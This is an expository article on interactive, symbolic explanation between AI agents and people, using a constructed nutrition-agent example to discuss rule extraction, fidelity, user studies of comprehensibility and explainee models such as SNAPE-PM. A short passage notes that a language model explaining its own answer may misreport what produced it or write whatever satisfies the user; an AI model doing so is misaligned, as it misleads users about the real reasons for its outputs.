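# Interactive explanation between AI agents and people: symbolic explanations built up step by step for the listener

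## The challenge and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of computer systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. The need is greatest where a system relies on a predictor such as a neural network. This is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score, and nobody can read its internal numbers as reasons. Many XAI methods deliver an explanation once, in a fixed form. In interactive explanation, the explainer (whoever gives the explanation) starts with something simple, watches how the explainee (whoever receives it) responds, and adds detail where the response shows a need for it. Either may be a person or a software agent, which is a program that acts for itself or for a user and exchanges messages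 with others.

A small constructed example shows where the difficulty lies. Ada wants to lower her cholesterol and asks a nutrition agent what to cook. The agent recommends lentil curry, with 24 g of protein and 3 g of saturated fat, over steak, with 40 g and 14 g. It works by three rules:

- R1: recommend a dish if it suits the user's goal and conflicts with nothing the user avoids.
- R2: a dish suits the goal if it has at least 20 g of protein and at most 5 g of saturated fat.
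- R3: a dish conflicts if it contains something the user does not eat.

The agent has no other grounds for recommending anything, so a dish that fails R2 stays off the list. As far as the agent knows, the curry contains nothing that Ada refuses to eat, and it passes. The steak has protein to spare and fails on saturated fat. (The thresholds serve the example and are not dietary advice.)

Now Ada asks why. The agent could print all three rules with the numbers filled in, which a dietitian might want but Ada might not finish reading. It could say that the curry suits her goal, but that wouldn't help if she doesn't know that saturated fat is linked to cholesterol. Or it could point out that the steak has 14 g of saturated fat against a limit of 5 g, which would be enough for someone who knows what saturated fat does and was thinking of steak. All three answers are correct, but which one helps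 depends on Ada, and the agent doesn't yet know enough about her to choose.

### The 2021 statement and the Expectation project

In *Expectation*, Calvaresi, Ciatto and colleagues (2021) made this difficulty part of the plan for a research project of the same name. They wrote that personalised explanation needs "human-intelligible (i.e., symbolic) explanations of incremental complexity", possibly adapted round by round to the user's cognitive capabilities and background knowledge. They concluded that this requires an interactive process both among the software agents and between the agents and the end-users.

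The project brought together groups at the University of Bologna, the University of Luxembourg, Özyeğin University in Istanbul and HES-SO, a Swiss university of applied sciences. It started on 1 April 2021 and was due to end in March 2024. The partners planned to give each user a personal software agent that would learn the user's circumstances, extract readable rules from its own predictor, use them to explain its recommendations, and trade rules with other users' agents through negotiation and argument. Raw personal data would stay close to the user. The test case was a nutrition adviser. By the time of EXPECTATION's *CHIST-ERA Project Periodic Report* (2023), the partners had designed a basic exchange for it in which the user sends a request with constraints, the agent returns a recipe with an explanation, and the user comments on either.

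Calvaresi and colleagues found that XAI in 2021 communicated mostly in one direction and ignored the explainee's context and background, among other shortcomings. The first criticism is now dated, since *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes several systems that take questions in plain language and match them to a suitable explanation method. The second is less dated, as that paper's experiments show.

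### The argument in five premises

Calvaresi and colleagues state their case in a few sentences and do not defend each step separately. It can be reconstructed as five premises, though they do not divide or word it this way themselves.

1. An explanation works only if it fits what the explainee knows and can follow.
2. For people, it has to come in readable symbols.
3. Its complexity should rise by steps.
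4. Nobody can fix the right fit beforehand, so the explainer has to find it by interaction.
5. Where several agents each hold part of the knowledge, they must explain themselves to each other too.

The claim about fit has the best outside support. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on a survey of more than 250 social science publications and reported that people fit their explanations to what they think the listener believes. Miller argues that software should do the same. The finding makes this plausible, but it concerns people explaining things to people, so it doesn't show that software explains better when it does this. Calvaresi and colleagues cite two of their own earlier conceptual papers for the claim, and no experiment.

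The requirement that explanations be symbolic depends on an "i.e." that equates "human-intelligible" with "symbolic". A symbolic explanation consists of discrete, readable units with agreed meanings, such as rules, arguments, proof steps or sentences. But people can also read line charts, which aren't symbolic in this sense, and a list of four thousand rules is symbolic but not much use to anybody. So a system can have either property without the other.

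The idea that explanations should grow more complex with each step gets the least argument. Miller's survey partly supports it, since it found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two causes picked from many. That is a reason to start with a small explanation, but not to make each addition more complex than the last. If Ada doesn't know why saturated fat matters, she needs a plain sentence about cholesterol rather than another rule.

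The challenge rests mainly on the claim that nobody can fit an explanation to its listener in advance. If a questionnaire told the agent everything relevant about Ada, it could pick the right answer at the first attempt and the dialogue would be unnecessary. Interaction is useful only because it provides evidence that a profile lacks. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to gather this evidence. An explainer can infer understanding from what the explainee does and asks, which may not reveal enough, or it can ask test questions, which may disrupt the conversation. The paper leaves open how to combine the two without annoying the user.

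The premise about several agents is independent of the others, since a single agent could satisfy all the rest, and a group of agents could trade rules with no person present. Calvaresi and colleagues include several agents because an agent that learns from one user's data alone cannot realistically give precise recommendations, and privacy and law often keep data from being moved. This shows that agents need to share something, but it takes a further step to conclude that they should share explanations rather than bare predictions.

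### Act, exchange and understanding

These premises use the word "explanation" in more than one sense. An explanation that grows more complex in steps is something the explainer produces. An explanation that takes interaction needs two parties, and one that "works" has changed what the explainee understands.

Omicini (2020), in *Not just for humans*, uses "explanation" only for the explainer's act. On his account, to explain something is to re-express it in another form. A mathematics teacher explains a curve by converting it from polar to Cartesian coordinates, or explains a formula by drawing the curve it defines. The act neither requires nor ensures that the explainee understands. He points out that textbooks contain explanations in this sense, although they address no particular reader. He also complains that the European "right to explanation" conflates making something understandable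 with understanding it.

*An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Calvaresi, Omicini and colleagues, 2020) defines explanation formally. I_A(X) is a number between 0 and 1 for how easily agent A, human or software, can assign a meaning to an object X. To explain X is to produce another object X′ such that I_A(X′) > I_A(X) for some agent A. We usually can't observe these numbers directly, but the definition depends only on which is larger. Because the condition has to hold only for some agent, a list of rules that a programmer finds easier to read than the neural network behind it counts as an explanation, whether or not Ada finds it easier too.

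"Explanation" can also mean a process that the explainer and explainee carry out together. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) takes this view from other recent work and compares the process to a student and a teacher searching together for the explanation the student needs. Adding an interactive screen to a finished output is not enough to count as explanation in this sense.

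The understanding that the explainee ends up with also needs its own test. The Expectation partners, who adapted a scheme by Hoffman and colleagues, distinguish two tests in their report. In the satisfaction test, users rate whether they feel that they understand. The comprehension test is more like an exam. Comprehension here means what an explainee can do after an explanation, such as predict the system's next output, so a user may be satisfied but comprehend little.

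Xuan and colleagues describe a case in which explanations were successfully delivered but did not produce correct understanding. They trained a neural network to score applications for a higher credit-card limit and showed nine interviewees three standard explanations of its score for an individual applicant. One was a curve showing how the score changes as a single feature of the application changes. The interviewees generally read the explanations correctly, but when they looked for information that an explanation did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For instance, they took the curve as evidence of how important the feature was, which it cannot establish.

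Some misreadings persisted even when the interviewees went on to use a dashboard with further explanations and a chat system that answered their questions with a suitable method. The researchers then built a chat system that first tells people which conclusions the current explanation cannot support and why, then offers an explanation that can answer their question. In an online study with 316 participants, this system significantly improved people's ability to spot unsupported conclusions. The nine interviews show that the error happens and how people reason their way into it, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

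### Local, global and contrastive explanations

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation describes how the system decides in general. "The curry has 24 g of protein and 3 g of saturated fat, so it is within both limits" is a local explanation. R1 to R3 together are a global explanation, and in Ada's case they are also exact, because the agent decides by applying them. If the agent used a neural network to decide, R1 to R3 would only approximate its behavior.

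Ciatto and colleagues define both kinds in the same way. An explanation of a model M on a set of inputs Z is a second model M′ for the same task. It is admissible if the difference in performance between M′ and M on Z stays below a small threshold δ. The explanation is global if Z contains all possible inputs and local if it contains only some of them. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe moving between the two as a three-way trade-off between how simple the substitute model is, how large a domain it covers, and how accurate it is there. They warn that a local substitute can mislead anyone who doesn't know where it stops being valid. Ada could make this mistake even with no neural network involved. If she is told that the steak failed on saturated fat, she may conclude that the agent rejects red meat. But R2 doesn't exclude red meat, and a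 lean cut with 5 g of saturated fat would pass.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the explainee expected or had in mind. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who work on the subject hold that every why-question has this form, even when the speaker leaves the foil out. Mittelstadt and colleagues, however, cite the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanation is always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for it if it were.

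That dispute does not affect the practical advantage, which is that the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ and can ignore all the other causes. To explain recommending curry rather than steak, the explainer can leave out protein, since both dishes have more than 20 g, and cite saturated fat. Curry has 3 g and steak has 14 g, and the limit is 5 g. If Ada had instead been thinking of a green salad with 4 g of protein and hardly any fat, the explainer would have had to cite protein rather than fat for the same recommendation.

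The explainer therefore has to find a foil, and the Expectation prototype chose its own. According to the project's report, it searched the recipes it had filtered out or scored lower and took the one whose ingredients overlapped most with the recommended dish. For a lentil curry, this method would tend to find another curry and would be unlikely to find steak. Unless Ada could say what she was comparing, an agent that relied on this method would explain a choice she had never considered.

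A few more terms concern the machinery behind such answers. The illustrations are constructed, like Ada herself.

| Term | Meaning | In Ada's case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge extraction | Deriving readable rules that imitate a trained predictor | A program derives R2 from a neural network's verdicts on many dishes |
| Knowledge injection | Feeding rules back into a predictor so that they change its behaviour | A dietitian lowers the fat limit to 4 g, and the network's verdicts shift |
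| Fidelity | The share of cases in which extracted rules give the same output as the predictor they imitate | Rules and network agree on 95 dishes out of 100: 95% |
| Faithfulness | Whether an explanation names what actually produced the output | The agent cites saturated fat, and saturated fat did exclude the steak |
| Explainee model | The explainer's running estimate of what the explainee knows, wants and can follow | The agent's guess that Ada has never linked saturated fat to cholesterol |
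| Increment | One further piece of an explanation, added after the explainee has responded to the previous one | Ada asks why fat matters, and the agent adds a sentence on cholesterol |
| Explanation protocol | The rules that fix which messages the two sides may send, in what order, and when the exchange ends | Ada may ask why, name another dish or accept; accepting ends the exchange |

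## What makes an explanation symbolic and intelligible

An explanation doesn't have to be symbolic to be intelligible, and using symbols doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Symbols might still be the best choice most of the time, but to judge that, we need to know what else an explainer could offer and how well people do when they are given rules to work with.

### Pointing, scoring and stating a rule

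*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes symbolic explanations from pointing explanations. In a pointing explanation, the explainer points to features of something both parties can see. This may be the only option when the two share little beyond their immediate surroundings. Pointing gets unwieldy for explaining a series of decisions, such as why someone took an earlier flight than expected, because the explainer has to point to past events.

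A symbolic explanation avoids this, but the two parties need a common vocabulary first. People tend to invent one when they don't have it. Basketball players, for example, say "pick and roll" for a pattern of movement that would take a lot of pointing to convey. Sreedharan and colleagues think that people prefer symbols because they are compact and easier to follow, even if the listener then has to picture the movement. They cite no experiment for this.

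A heat map points to the parts of an image that counted most towards a network's output by colouring them. Suppose Ada photographs her plate and a network labels the picture "steak". The heat map might highlight the dark edge of the meat. Ada can see where the evidence was, but she can't tell whether the network responded to the colour, the grill marks or the shape.

When the inputs already have names, such as protein and saturated fat, an explainer can give each one an importance score, commonly a Shapley value. In one version, the explainer starts from a reference case, replaces its input values one by one with those of the case being explained, and records how much each replacement changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change from replacing it, taken over all possible orders of replacement.

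A recommendation counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the curry is the reference for the steak. Replacing the curry's protein with the steak's 40 g doesn't change the verdict, because the dish still passes R2, so protein scores 0. Replacing the curry's saturated fat with the steak's 14 g changes the verdict from 1 to 0, so saturated fat scores −1. The scores are the same whichever replacement is made first.

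Suppose the reference is now the green salad, which has 4 g of protein and hardly any fat. If protein changes first, the verdict rises from 0 to 1, and changing fat then returns it to 0. If fat changes first, the verdict stays at 0 throughout. On average, protein scores +0.5 and fat −0.5. Both sets of scores are correct for the same steak and the same rules.

Importance scores are partly symbolic, since they use names that both parties know. But neither set includes the 5 g limit, so Ada can't use them to work out whether a leaner cut would pass. R2 includes that limit. The best argument for rules over scores and heat maps is that the explainee can apply a rule's condition to the next case without asking again.

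### Changing the representation

Omicini counts any re-expression as an explanation, so for him the choice between a rule and a drawing is a choice of notation. He takes his terms from research on mathematics teaching, where a "register" is a system of signs such as algebra, drawing or ordinary language. Rewriting something within one register is a "treatment", and moving it into another is a "conversion".

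The equation r = 2 cos θ describes a curve, where r is the distance from the origin and θ is the angle from the horizontal axis. Multiplying both sides by r gives r² = 2r cos θ. Since x = r cos θ and r² = x² + y², this becomes x² + y² = 2x, which rearranges to (x − 1)² + y² = 1. These steps are a treatment, because they turn one equation into another. Drawing the circle of radius 1 around the point (1, 0) is a conversion, because it turns the equation into a picture. A student who doesn't understand the first equation may recognise the drawing.

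Ada's agent could perform a treatment by merging R1 to R3 into a single sentence. For a conversion, it could plot every dish by protein and saturated fat and shade the corner where dishes pass R2. The chart would be easy to read and would probably work better than the rules for comparing a dozen dishes.

So this account gives no reason to think rules are especially intelligible. Omicini argues for symbols by pointing out that people developed language, writing and books to share knowledge across places and times. He concludes that nobody can share knowledge systematically without representing it in symbols. That is a good reason for software agents to use symbols when they pass on what they have learned, but it doesn't show that Ada would understand a rule better than a chart.

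Both equations and the drawing of the circle describe exactly the same points. Explanations of neural networks are usually less exact. When a network is converted into a few rules, the rules normally match it only in part, and the explainer has to measure how much the conversion lost.

### Getting rules out of a neural network

Suppose that Ada's agent decides with a neural network, and that somebody wants to derive rules like R1 to R3 from it. Calvaresi and colleagues describe the typical practice as training a readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, on the network's outputs. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

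1. Collect 200 dishes that contain nothing Ada avoids, and run each one through the network. It recommends 60 of them.
2. Label every dish with the network's verdict. A dietitian's opinion of the dish plays no part, because the aim is to imitate the network, including its mistakes.
3. Fit a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The fitting program tries many questions and keeps the one that best separates recommended dishes from the rest. Say this is "at most 5 g of saturated fat?". The network recommends 57 of the 90 dishes that pass, and only 3 of the 110 that fail. For the 90, the best next question is "at least 20 g of protein?". Here 60 dishes pass, of which the network recommends 55, and 30 fail, of which it recommends 2.
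4. Read each path through the tree as a rule. The path with two yeses is R2.
5. Count the disagreements. There are 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 among 200 dishes, so the rules match the network on 95% of them. But the program chose its questions to suit these dishes, so the fair test uses dishes that it has never seen. On 100 new ones, the rules match the network on 92.

The fidelity of these rules is therefore 92/100 = 0.92. On the other eight dishes, an explanation drawn from the rules is wrong about the system. For example, the network might reject a bean stew with 22 g of protein and 4 g of saturated fat that R2 would accept. The agent can easily catch these cases by comparing the outputs of the network and the rules before it explains anything, and it can withhold the rule when they differ.

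Errors are harder to catch among the other 92. The rules and the network give the same verdict on these dishes, but possibly for different reasons. The network might reject the steak because of its salt, and R2 would still match its verdict if salty dishes also tend to be fatty. Calvaresi and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of current methods, because a tree placed on top of a predictor reconstructs the outcomes without mirroring the process that produced them. So at a fidelity of 0.92, at least eight explanations in a hundred are wrong about the system, and possibly many more.

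A fidelity score also needs a baseline. In the example, the network rejected 140 of the first 200 dishes, so a rule that rejects everything would score 0.70 on them without explaining anything. With only 100 test dishes, a score of 0.92 means the true fidelity could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.85 and 0.96, and the score is little evidence of fidelity on kinds of dishes the test didn't include.

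Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which compares verdicts with the correct answers. If the network wrongly rejects a healthy stew and the rules accept it, the rules are more accurate but less faithful to the network. Ada might prefer the rules for advice, but they would explain the network's rejection badly.

PSyKE, a software platform from the University of Bologna, includes several extraction methods that work from outside in this way. DEXiRE, a tool by members of the Expectation project, uses the network's internal units instead. It rounds the output of each hidden unit (one of the network's intermediate calculations) to "on" or "off" and finds rules that connect each layer with the next. Then it substitutes these rules into each other until they link the inputs directly to the final verdict.

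Suppose a dish is recommended when units h1 and h2 are both on, h1 is on when saturated fat is at most 5 g, and h2 is on when protein is at least 20 g. Substituting the conditions for h1 and h2 gives R2. Deriving rules through the units brings them closer to the network's actual steps. But rounding the units' outputs changes the network, since 0.51 and 0.99 may both become "on", so these rules also need a fidelity test.

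Both approaches need inputs that mean something to people. Calvaresi and colleagues note that existing extraction techniques mostly rely on structured data with few features. A table of nutrients has a column for saturated fat, but a photograph has only pixels, and a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 wouldn't help Ada. If DEXiRE stopped before the last substitution, it would give her the rule "recommend if h1 and h2 are on". This rule is short, symbolic and possibly true of the network, but she wouldn't know what it meant.

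### Whether people can use learned rules

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a test for this in 1988. A machine learner meets his weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states in symbols what it has learned. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches a person what it has learned, so that the person does better than someone who studied only the examples. With its "i.e.", the Expectation plan wrongly equates the strong criterion with the ultra-strong one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that under the ultra-strong criterion, whether an explanation works is an empirical question.

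In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) define the comprehensibility of a set of rules, for a given group of people, as the group's average accuracy when they study the rules briefly and then use them to classify new cases without looking at the rules again. They modelled this definition on school comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it.

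Their first experiment tested 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken at least one course in Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. Each student got four short programs that defined family relations, with the name of the relation hidden behind the letter p. In some versions the rules used the words "mother" and "father", and in others they used q1 and q2. Some programs also had a helper rule that meant "parent", which cuts the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three. The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to say what p stood for. Their average scores out of seven were:

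| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46 students) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50 students) | 5.04 (23 students) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54 students) | 5.78 (18 students) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32 students) | 3.08 (39 students) |

Students who could name the relation did clearly better on all four programs. This doesn't prove that the name helped, since people who understand a program can usually name the relation anyway. But there is a hint that it did from a pilot with 16 computer science students. About a third of them made notes, and some of these notes showed that they had named the relations before answering, without being told to.

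Shortening the rules helped little. The helper rule raised scores only for great-grandparent, when the names were meaningless and the naming question came last, and even then the effect was marginal (p = 0.09). Students scored lowest on the definition of an ancestor, although it has at most four rules. The definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), which people find hard to follow however short it is. But every student saw this program last, so tiredness may have contributed to the low scores.

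The second experiment used Metagol, an inductive logic programming system that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. These rules are all that the program learns, so there is no hidden network that they could misrepresent. Muggleton and colleagues found that participants could not learn a relational concept from examples on their own, but could apply the definition that Metagol had learned. This was the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong criterion, and it is good evidence that rules can teach people things they would otherwise miss.

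Rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested this with the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. The nine squares became territories on three islands, so that players wouldn't recognise the game and fall back on what they already knew. A learning program found rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves:

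- **One move:** make a move that wins.
- **Two moves:** make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that after the next move you have no pair but can win by the two-move rule.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in 15 new ones. During training, everyone saw the right answers, and half also saw the rules applied to the position in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 people from an online work platform, 29 in each group, who had middling scores on the first 15 positions.

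The effect of the explanations depended on the rule, although the program, the way it was explained and the people were the same. The explanations helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028) and made no difference to one-move wins. For three-move wins, the group became worse after receiving explanations (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first is on learning the rule. They treat the learner as searching through all the programs that could be the right one, and estimate the number of candidates as mⁿ · p^((1+j)n), where n is the number of rules in the program, m is the number of templates that a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, which gives 2^(5n) candidates. That is about a thousand for two rules, a million for four,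 and 34 billion for the seven that a three-move win requires. They expect the explanation to do harm when the number of candidates exceeds some limit, which differs between groups of people.

The other limit concerns the work of applying the rule, which is measured by the number of symbols a person would have to handle. A board counts as 10 symbols (one for the board and one for each square), and a single move counts as 34. If following the rule takes as many symbols as working out the answer directly, the rule doesn't help. This fits the one-move wins, where the rule is just to look for a winning move.

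The idea is plausible, but the evidence for the exact limits is thin. Ai and colleagues set the first limit at two rules for the online participants, based on how much of the strategy people mentioned in written answers during the same study. A limit fixed beforehand would have been a stricter test. They had only nine students to analyse in a second sample and found no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect either, which they attributed to adults already knowing the game and schoolchildren being overwhelmed.

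The explanations made online participants better at finding the move in two-move wins, but few could say why it was right. Participants who had seen explanations gave 37 written answers about these wins, and only two stated the strategy well. Testing explainees by asking them to state the rule may therefore miss an improvement in their play.

So R2 is probably safe to show Ada, since it has two conditions and saves her some work. A rule set extracted from a large network might have hundreds of conditions, and higher fidelity usually takes more of them. An explainer that adds forty exceptions to raise fidelity from 0.92 to 0.99 may produce rules that describe the network better but leave Ada worse off than no explanation would. One remedy Ai and colleagues suggest is to teach a complex rule in small parts, but then the explainer also has to choose their order.

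### When a language model writes the explanation

Most people would rather read a rule in English than in Prolog. In earlier trials, researchers translated learned rules into English using handwritten templates, and had to write new ones for every subject area. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models for the translation instead.

The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the suspect gates in half. A test that separates a fraction q of the suspect gates from the rest yields −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of information. With eight suspect gates, a four-four split yields 1 bit, and a two-six split yields about 0.81.

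An inductive logic programming system learned this strategy as a handful of small programs. Two language models specialised in code described the programs in English, another model merged the descriptions into one explanation, and three models graded the results. They gave these texts higher grades than the hand-made templates from earlier studies, including those for the Island Game. The researchers then read the top quarter and chose among them by correctness first and grade second. This was sensible because some highly graded explanations of how to split the suspects were badly wrong, as they did not account for the structure of the circuit.

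The trial compared 40 people who learned from examples alone, 62 who also got the chosen explanations, and 42 who got short texts by human experts. Everyone then chose which test to run first on new circuits and on two similar problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and a number in a sorted list. The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

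In a further analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, those who read the experts' texts scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuit problems than those who learned alone or read the language models' texts. Ai and colleagues call this result exploratory, and it needs a new trial before anyone relies on it. They think the models' texts did worse because they were long, whereas the experts gave little more than the decision rule. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well write better explanations. But the graders were also language models, and their grades did not predict what people learned, so a higher grade for a newer model would not show that people learn more from it.

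These texts were in plain English, and the researchers had checked that they were correct. If symbols in a familiar language were enough to make an explanation intelligible, the texts should have helped.

Such prose consists of words with agreed meanings, but it may not be symbolic in the sense that matters here. When a program applies R2, the rule produces the verdict, whereas nothing guarantees that a language model's sentence matches the computation it describes. In the circuit study, the researchers could spot errors in the text because they had a learned program to compare it with. When a language model explains its own answer, there is usually no such program, and its account may misreport what produced the answer.

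Sreedharan and colleagues ask that an explanation be sound, meaning that it gives the real reason for the decision and that the decision changes if that reason no longer holds. If a bank refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then produces some, the bank should reverse its refusal. They contrast this with a language model that writes whatever is likely to satisfy the user.

The test is useful, but it can wrongly rule out a true explanation. A pasta dish with 12 g of saturated fat and 15 g of protein violates both parts of R2. Its fat content is a reason to reject it, but a version with less fat would still be rejected for its protein content. So the explainer has to say whether it is giving the only reason or one of several.

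Some prose is too vague to test. Ada can check "The steak has 14 g of saturated fat and your limit is 5 g" by asking about a cut with 4 g. "The steak is a bit heavy for your goals" is just as readable, but it states no limit, so no cut of meat could prove it wrong. An agent that has R2 can let a language model put it into words, then check that the sentence still includes the 5 g limit before Ada reads it.

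## What the explainer knows about the explainee

An explainer can fit an explanation to a listener only if it has some estimate of what the listener knows, wants and can follow. Software can store this estimate, called an explainee model, as a profile of the listener, a record of past conversations, a set of probabilities, or a representation of how the listener thinks the agent works. Each form changes differently when the listener responds, and each leaves something out.

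### Profiles

A profile is a list of attributes with a value for each. Ada's profile might record her age, how often she cooks, and that she has no training in nutrition. She can enter the values herself, or the agent can infer them from what she does. When a value changes, the new one replaces the old.

In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues suggest that a profile could also cover cultural background, interest in technology, mood and social setting. They lean towards inferring these values, because people may be less willing to accept an agent that nobody has set up properly.

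Profiles suit facts that rarely change, so they are bad at tracking what someone learns during a conversation. After the agent explains saturated fat to Ada, her profile still says she has no training in nutrition, so an agent relying on it could explain saturated fat again. The profile could also mislead the agent from the start, since Ada may have read about saturated fat when her father had a heart attack.

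Even a system with a good profile of the user may not use it in its explanations. In *SNAPE-PM*, Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025) looked at earlier work in which language models explain recommendations, and found that these systems mostly adapt the recommendation to the user, not the explanation. Other researchers had discussed GPT-4's ability to write for particular groups of users, but hadn't made clear how it would identify a user's group.

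### A record of past conversations

Spillner and colleagues propose that an agent should also keep track of which of its own beliefs the user seems to share. They have in mind household agents that deal with the same person over a long time and reason with explicit facts and rules. They assume that a user who asks for an explanation was surprised by something, so the agent must have relied on a fact or rule that she doesn't share. They call what isn't shared the "uncommon ground", and the agent has to guess which facts or rules it includes.

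In one example, a robot has helped its owner bake a birthday cake. The cake has to stay cool until the evening and is too big for the fridge. It's cool outside, so the robot puts the cake on the patio table, and the owner asks why.

The robot could give the last step of its reasoning, that the cake needed another place because it has to stay cool and can't go in the fridge. Or it could give its most specific rule, that things of this size don't fit in the fridge. But the owner may already know both and have expected the cake in the hallway, because she hasn't noticed how cool it is outside. Then only the temperature on the patio would explain the robot's choice to her.

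To find the missing piece, the robot gives its facts and rules marks of support. In the example, a fact has three marks if the owner told it to the robot, two if the robot knows she has seen it, and one if it is a common fact that she has agreed with before. A rule has three marks if she has endorsed it, two if she has followed it, and one if the robot has acted on it without her objecting. The robot then explains whichever fact or rule in its reasoning has the fewest marks. Nothing the owner has said or done supports the temperature on the patio, so the robot tells her about that.

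Ada's agent could do the same. She gave it the list of foods she avoids, so that list gets three marks. She has cooked several of its high-protein dishes without complaint, so the protein condition gets one. The agent has no such evidence for the 5 g limit on saturated fat, so it would mention that limit.

Spillner and colleagues concede that several items may have no marks, and that old marks mislead the agent if the user has changed her mind. The weakest mark is also doubtful, because it relies on taking silence as agreement. Ada may have enjoyed a high-protein dish without realising that protein was why the agent chose it. The marks attach only to the agent's own beliefs, so the scheme cannot record a mistaken belief of Ada's, such as that the agent rejects all red meat. Spillner and colleagues propose the scheme but did not test it on users.

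### Turning responses into probabilities

Marks of support show which beliefs Ada is more likely to share, but not how likely she is to share them. An agent can instead give each possibility a probability and update it using Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicts what Ada just did.

Take the question of whether Ada knows what saturated fat is. With invented numbers, the agent starts at 0.5 and mentions saturated fat, and Ada says "okay". Someone who knows the term would say this with probability 0.9, and someone who doesn't would say it with probability 0.4, because people often say "okay" to keep a conversation moving. The new estimate is

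(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

Then she asks what "saturated" means. Someone who knows would ask this with probability 0.1, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.6. So the estimate falls to

(0.69 × 0.1) / (0.69 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

Her "okay" raised the odds that she knows the term by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and her question cut them by a factor of six. On these numbers, it would take three okays to outweigh one question. Even that gives the okays too much weight, because it treats each one as new evidence, and someone who says "okay" out of politeness will readily say it again.

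Acknowledgements are therefore weak evidence of understanding, and how weak depends on the person. If Ada says "okay" to 80% of the things she doesn't understand, her first "okay" would raise the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.53.

Unlike a profile or a count of marks, probabilities let an agent represent uncertainty and revise its estimates up or down. But someone has to list the possibilities beforehand. If the only options are that Ada knows what saturated fat is or that she doesn't, the agent can't represent her mistaken belief that it is a kind of protein.

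### How SNAPE-PM picks its next move

Robrecht and colleagues at Bielefeld University built SNAPE-PM, a program that keeps many such estimates at once. It explains the board game Quarto, in which your opponent chooses the piece you have to place. PM stands for "partner model", their term for an explainee model.

One part of the model covers what the explainee knows. The program stores the game as a network of small facts and gives each fact a level of understanding, which goes up when the explainee responds positively to that fact and down when she responds negatively. She can click a smiling or frowning face, type a question, or do nothing.

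The other part concerns the person. It has four variables, each of which can be low, medium or high, and the program estimates the probability of each value:

- **Expertise** with board games goes up with positive clicks. In an earlier study, people who rated themselves as more expert had clicked the positive button more often. Negative clicks had shown no such link.
- **Cognitive load**, meaning how much of her working memory the explanation takes up, goes up when she types more slowly and deletes more than she usually does. Higher expertise lowers it.
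- **Attentiveness** goes down when she gives little feedback of any kind, since distracted listeners respond less.
- **Cooperativeness** goes up when she types questions. It is tied to attentiveness, because people can't ask about something they haven't taken in.

At each turn the program starts from its previous estimate and revises it in light of what she did. Silence counts as evidence too.

SNAPE-PM chooses its next step using a Markov decision process, which describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for taking it. The program can introduce a new fact, go deeper into one it has already given, or answer a question, and it has several ways of wording each. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate many possible sequences of moves and pick the step that does best. When its estimate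 of the explainee changes, the probabilities and expected rewards change too, so it builds and solves a new decision problem. It works on one block of related facts at a time to keep this fast.

The formulas show how an estimate turns into a choice of words. Let e be the expected level of expertise, from 0 to 1, and c the complexity of a new fact, from 1 to 3. The program predicts these levels of understanding:

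- after a plain statement ("Your opponent picks the piece for you"): ½ (1 + 0.5e/c)
- after a comparison with another game ("Unlike in chess, your opponent picks the piece for you"): ½ (1 + e²/c)

The plain statement and the comparison score equally at e = 0.5. For a simple fact (c = 1) and a near-beginner (e = 0.2), the plain statement scores higher, 0.55 to 0.52. For an expert (e = 0.9), the comparison scores much higher, 0.91 to 0.73. This makes sense, since a comparison with chess is only useful to people who know chess.

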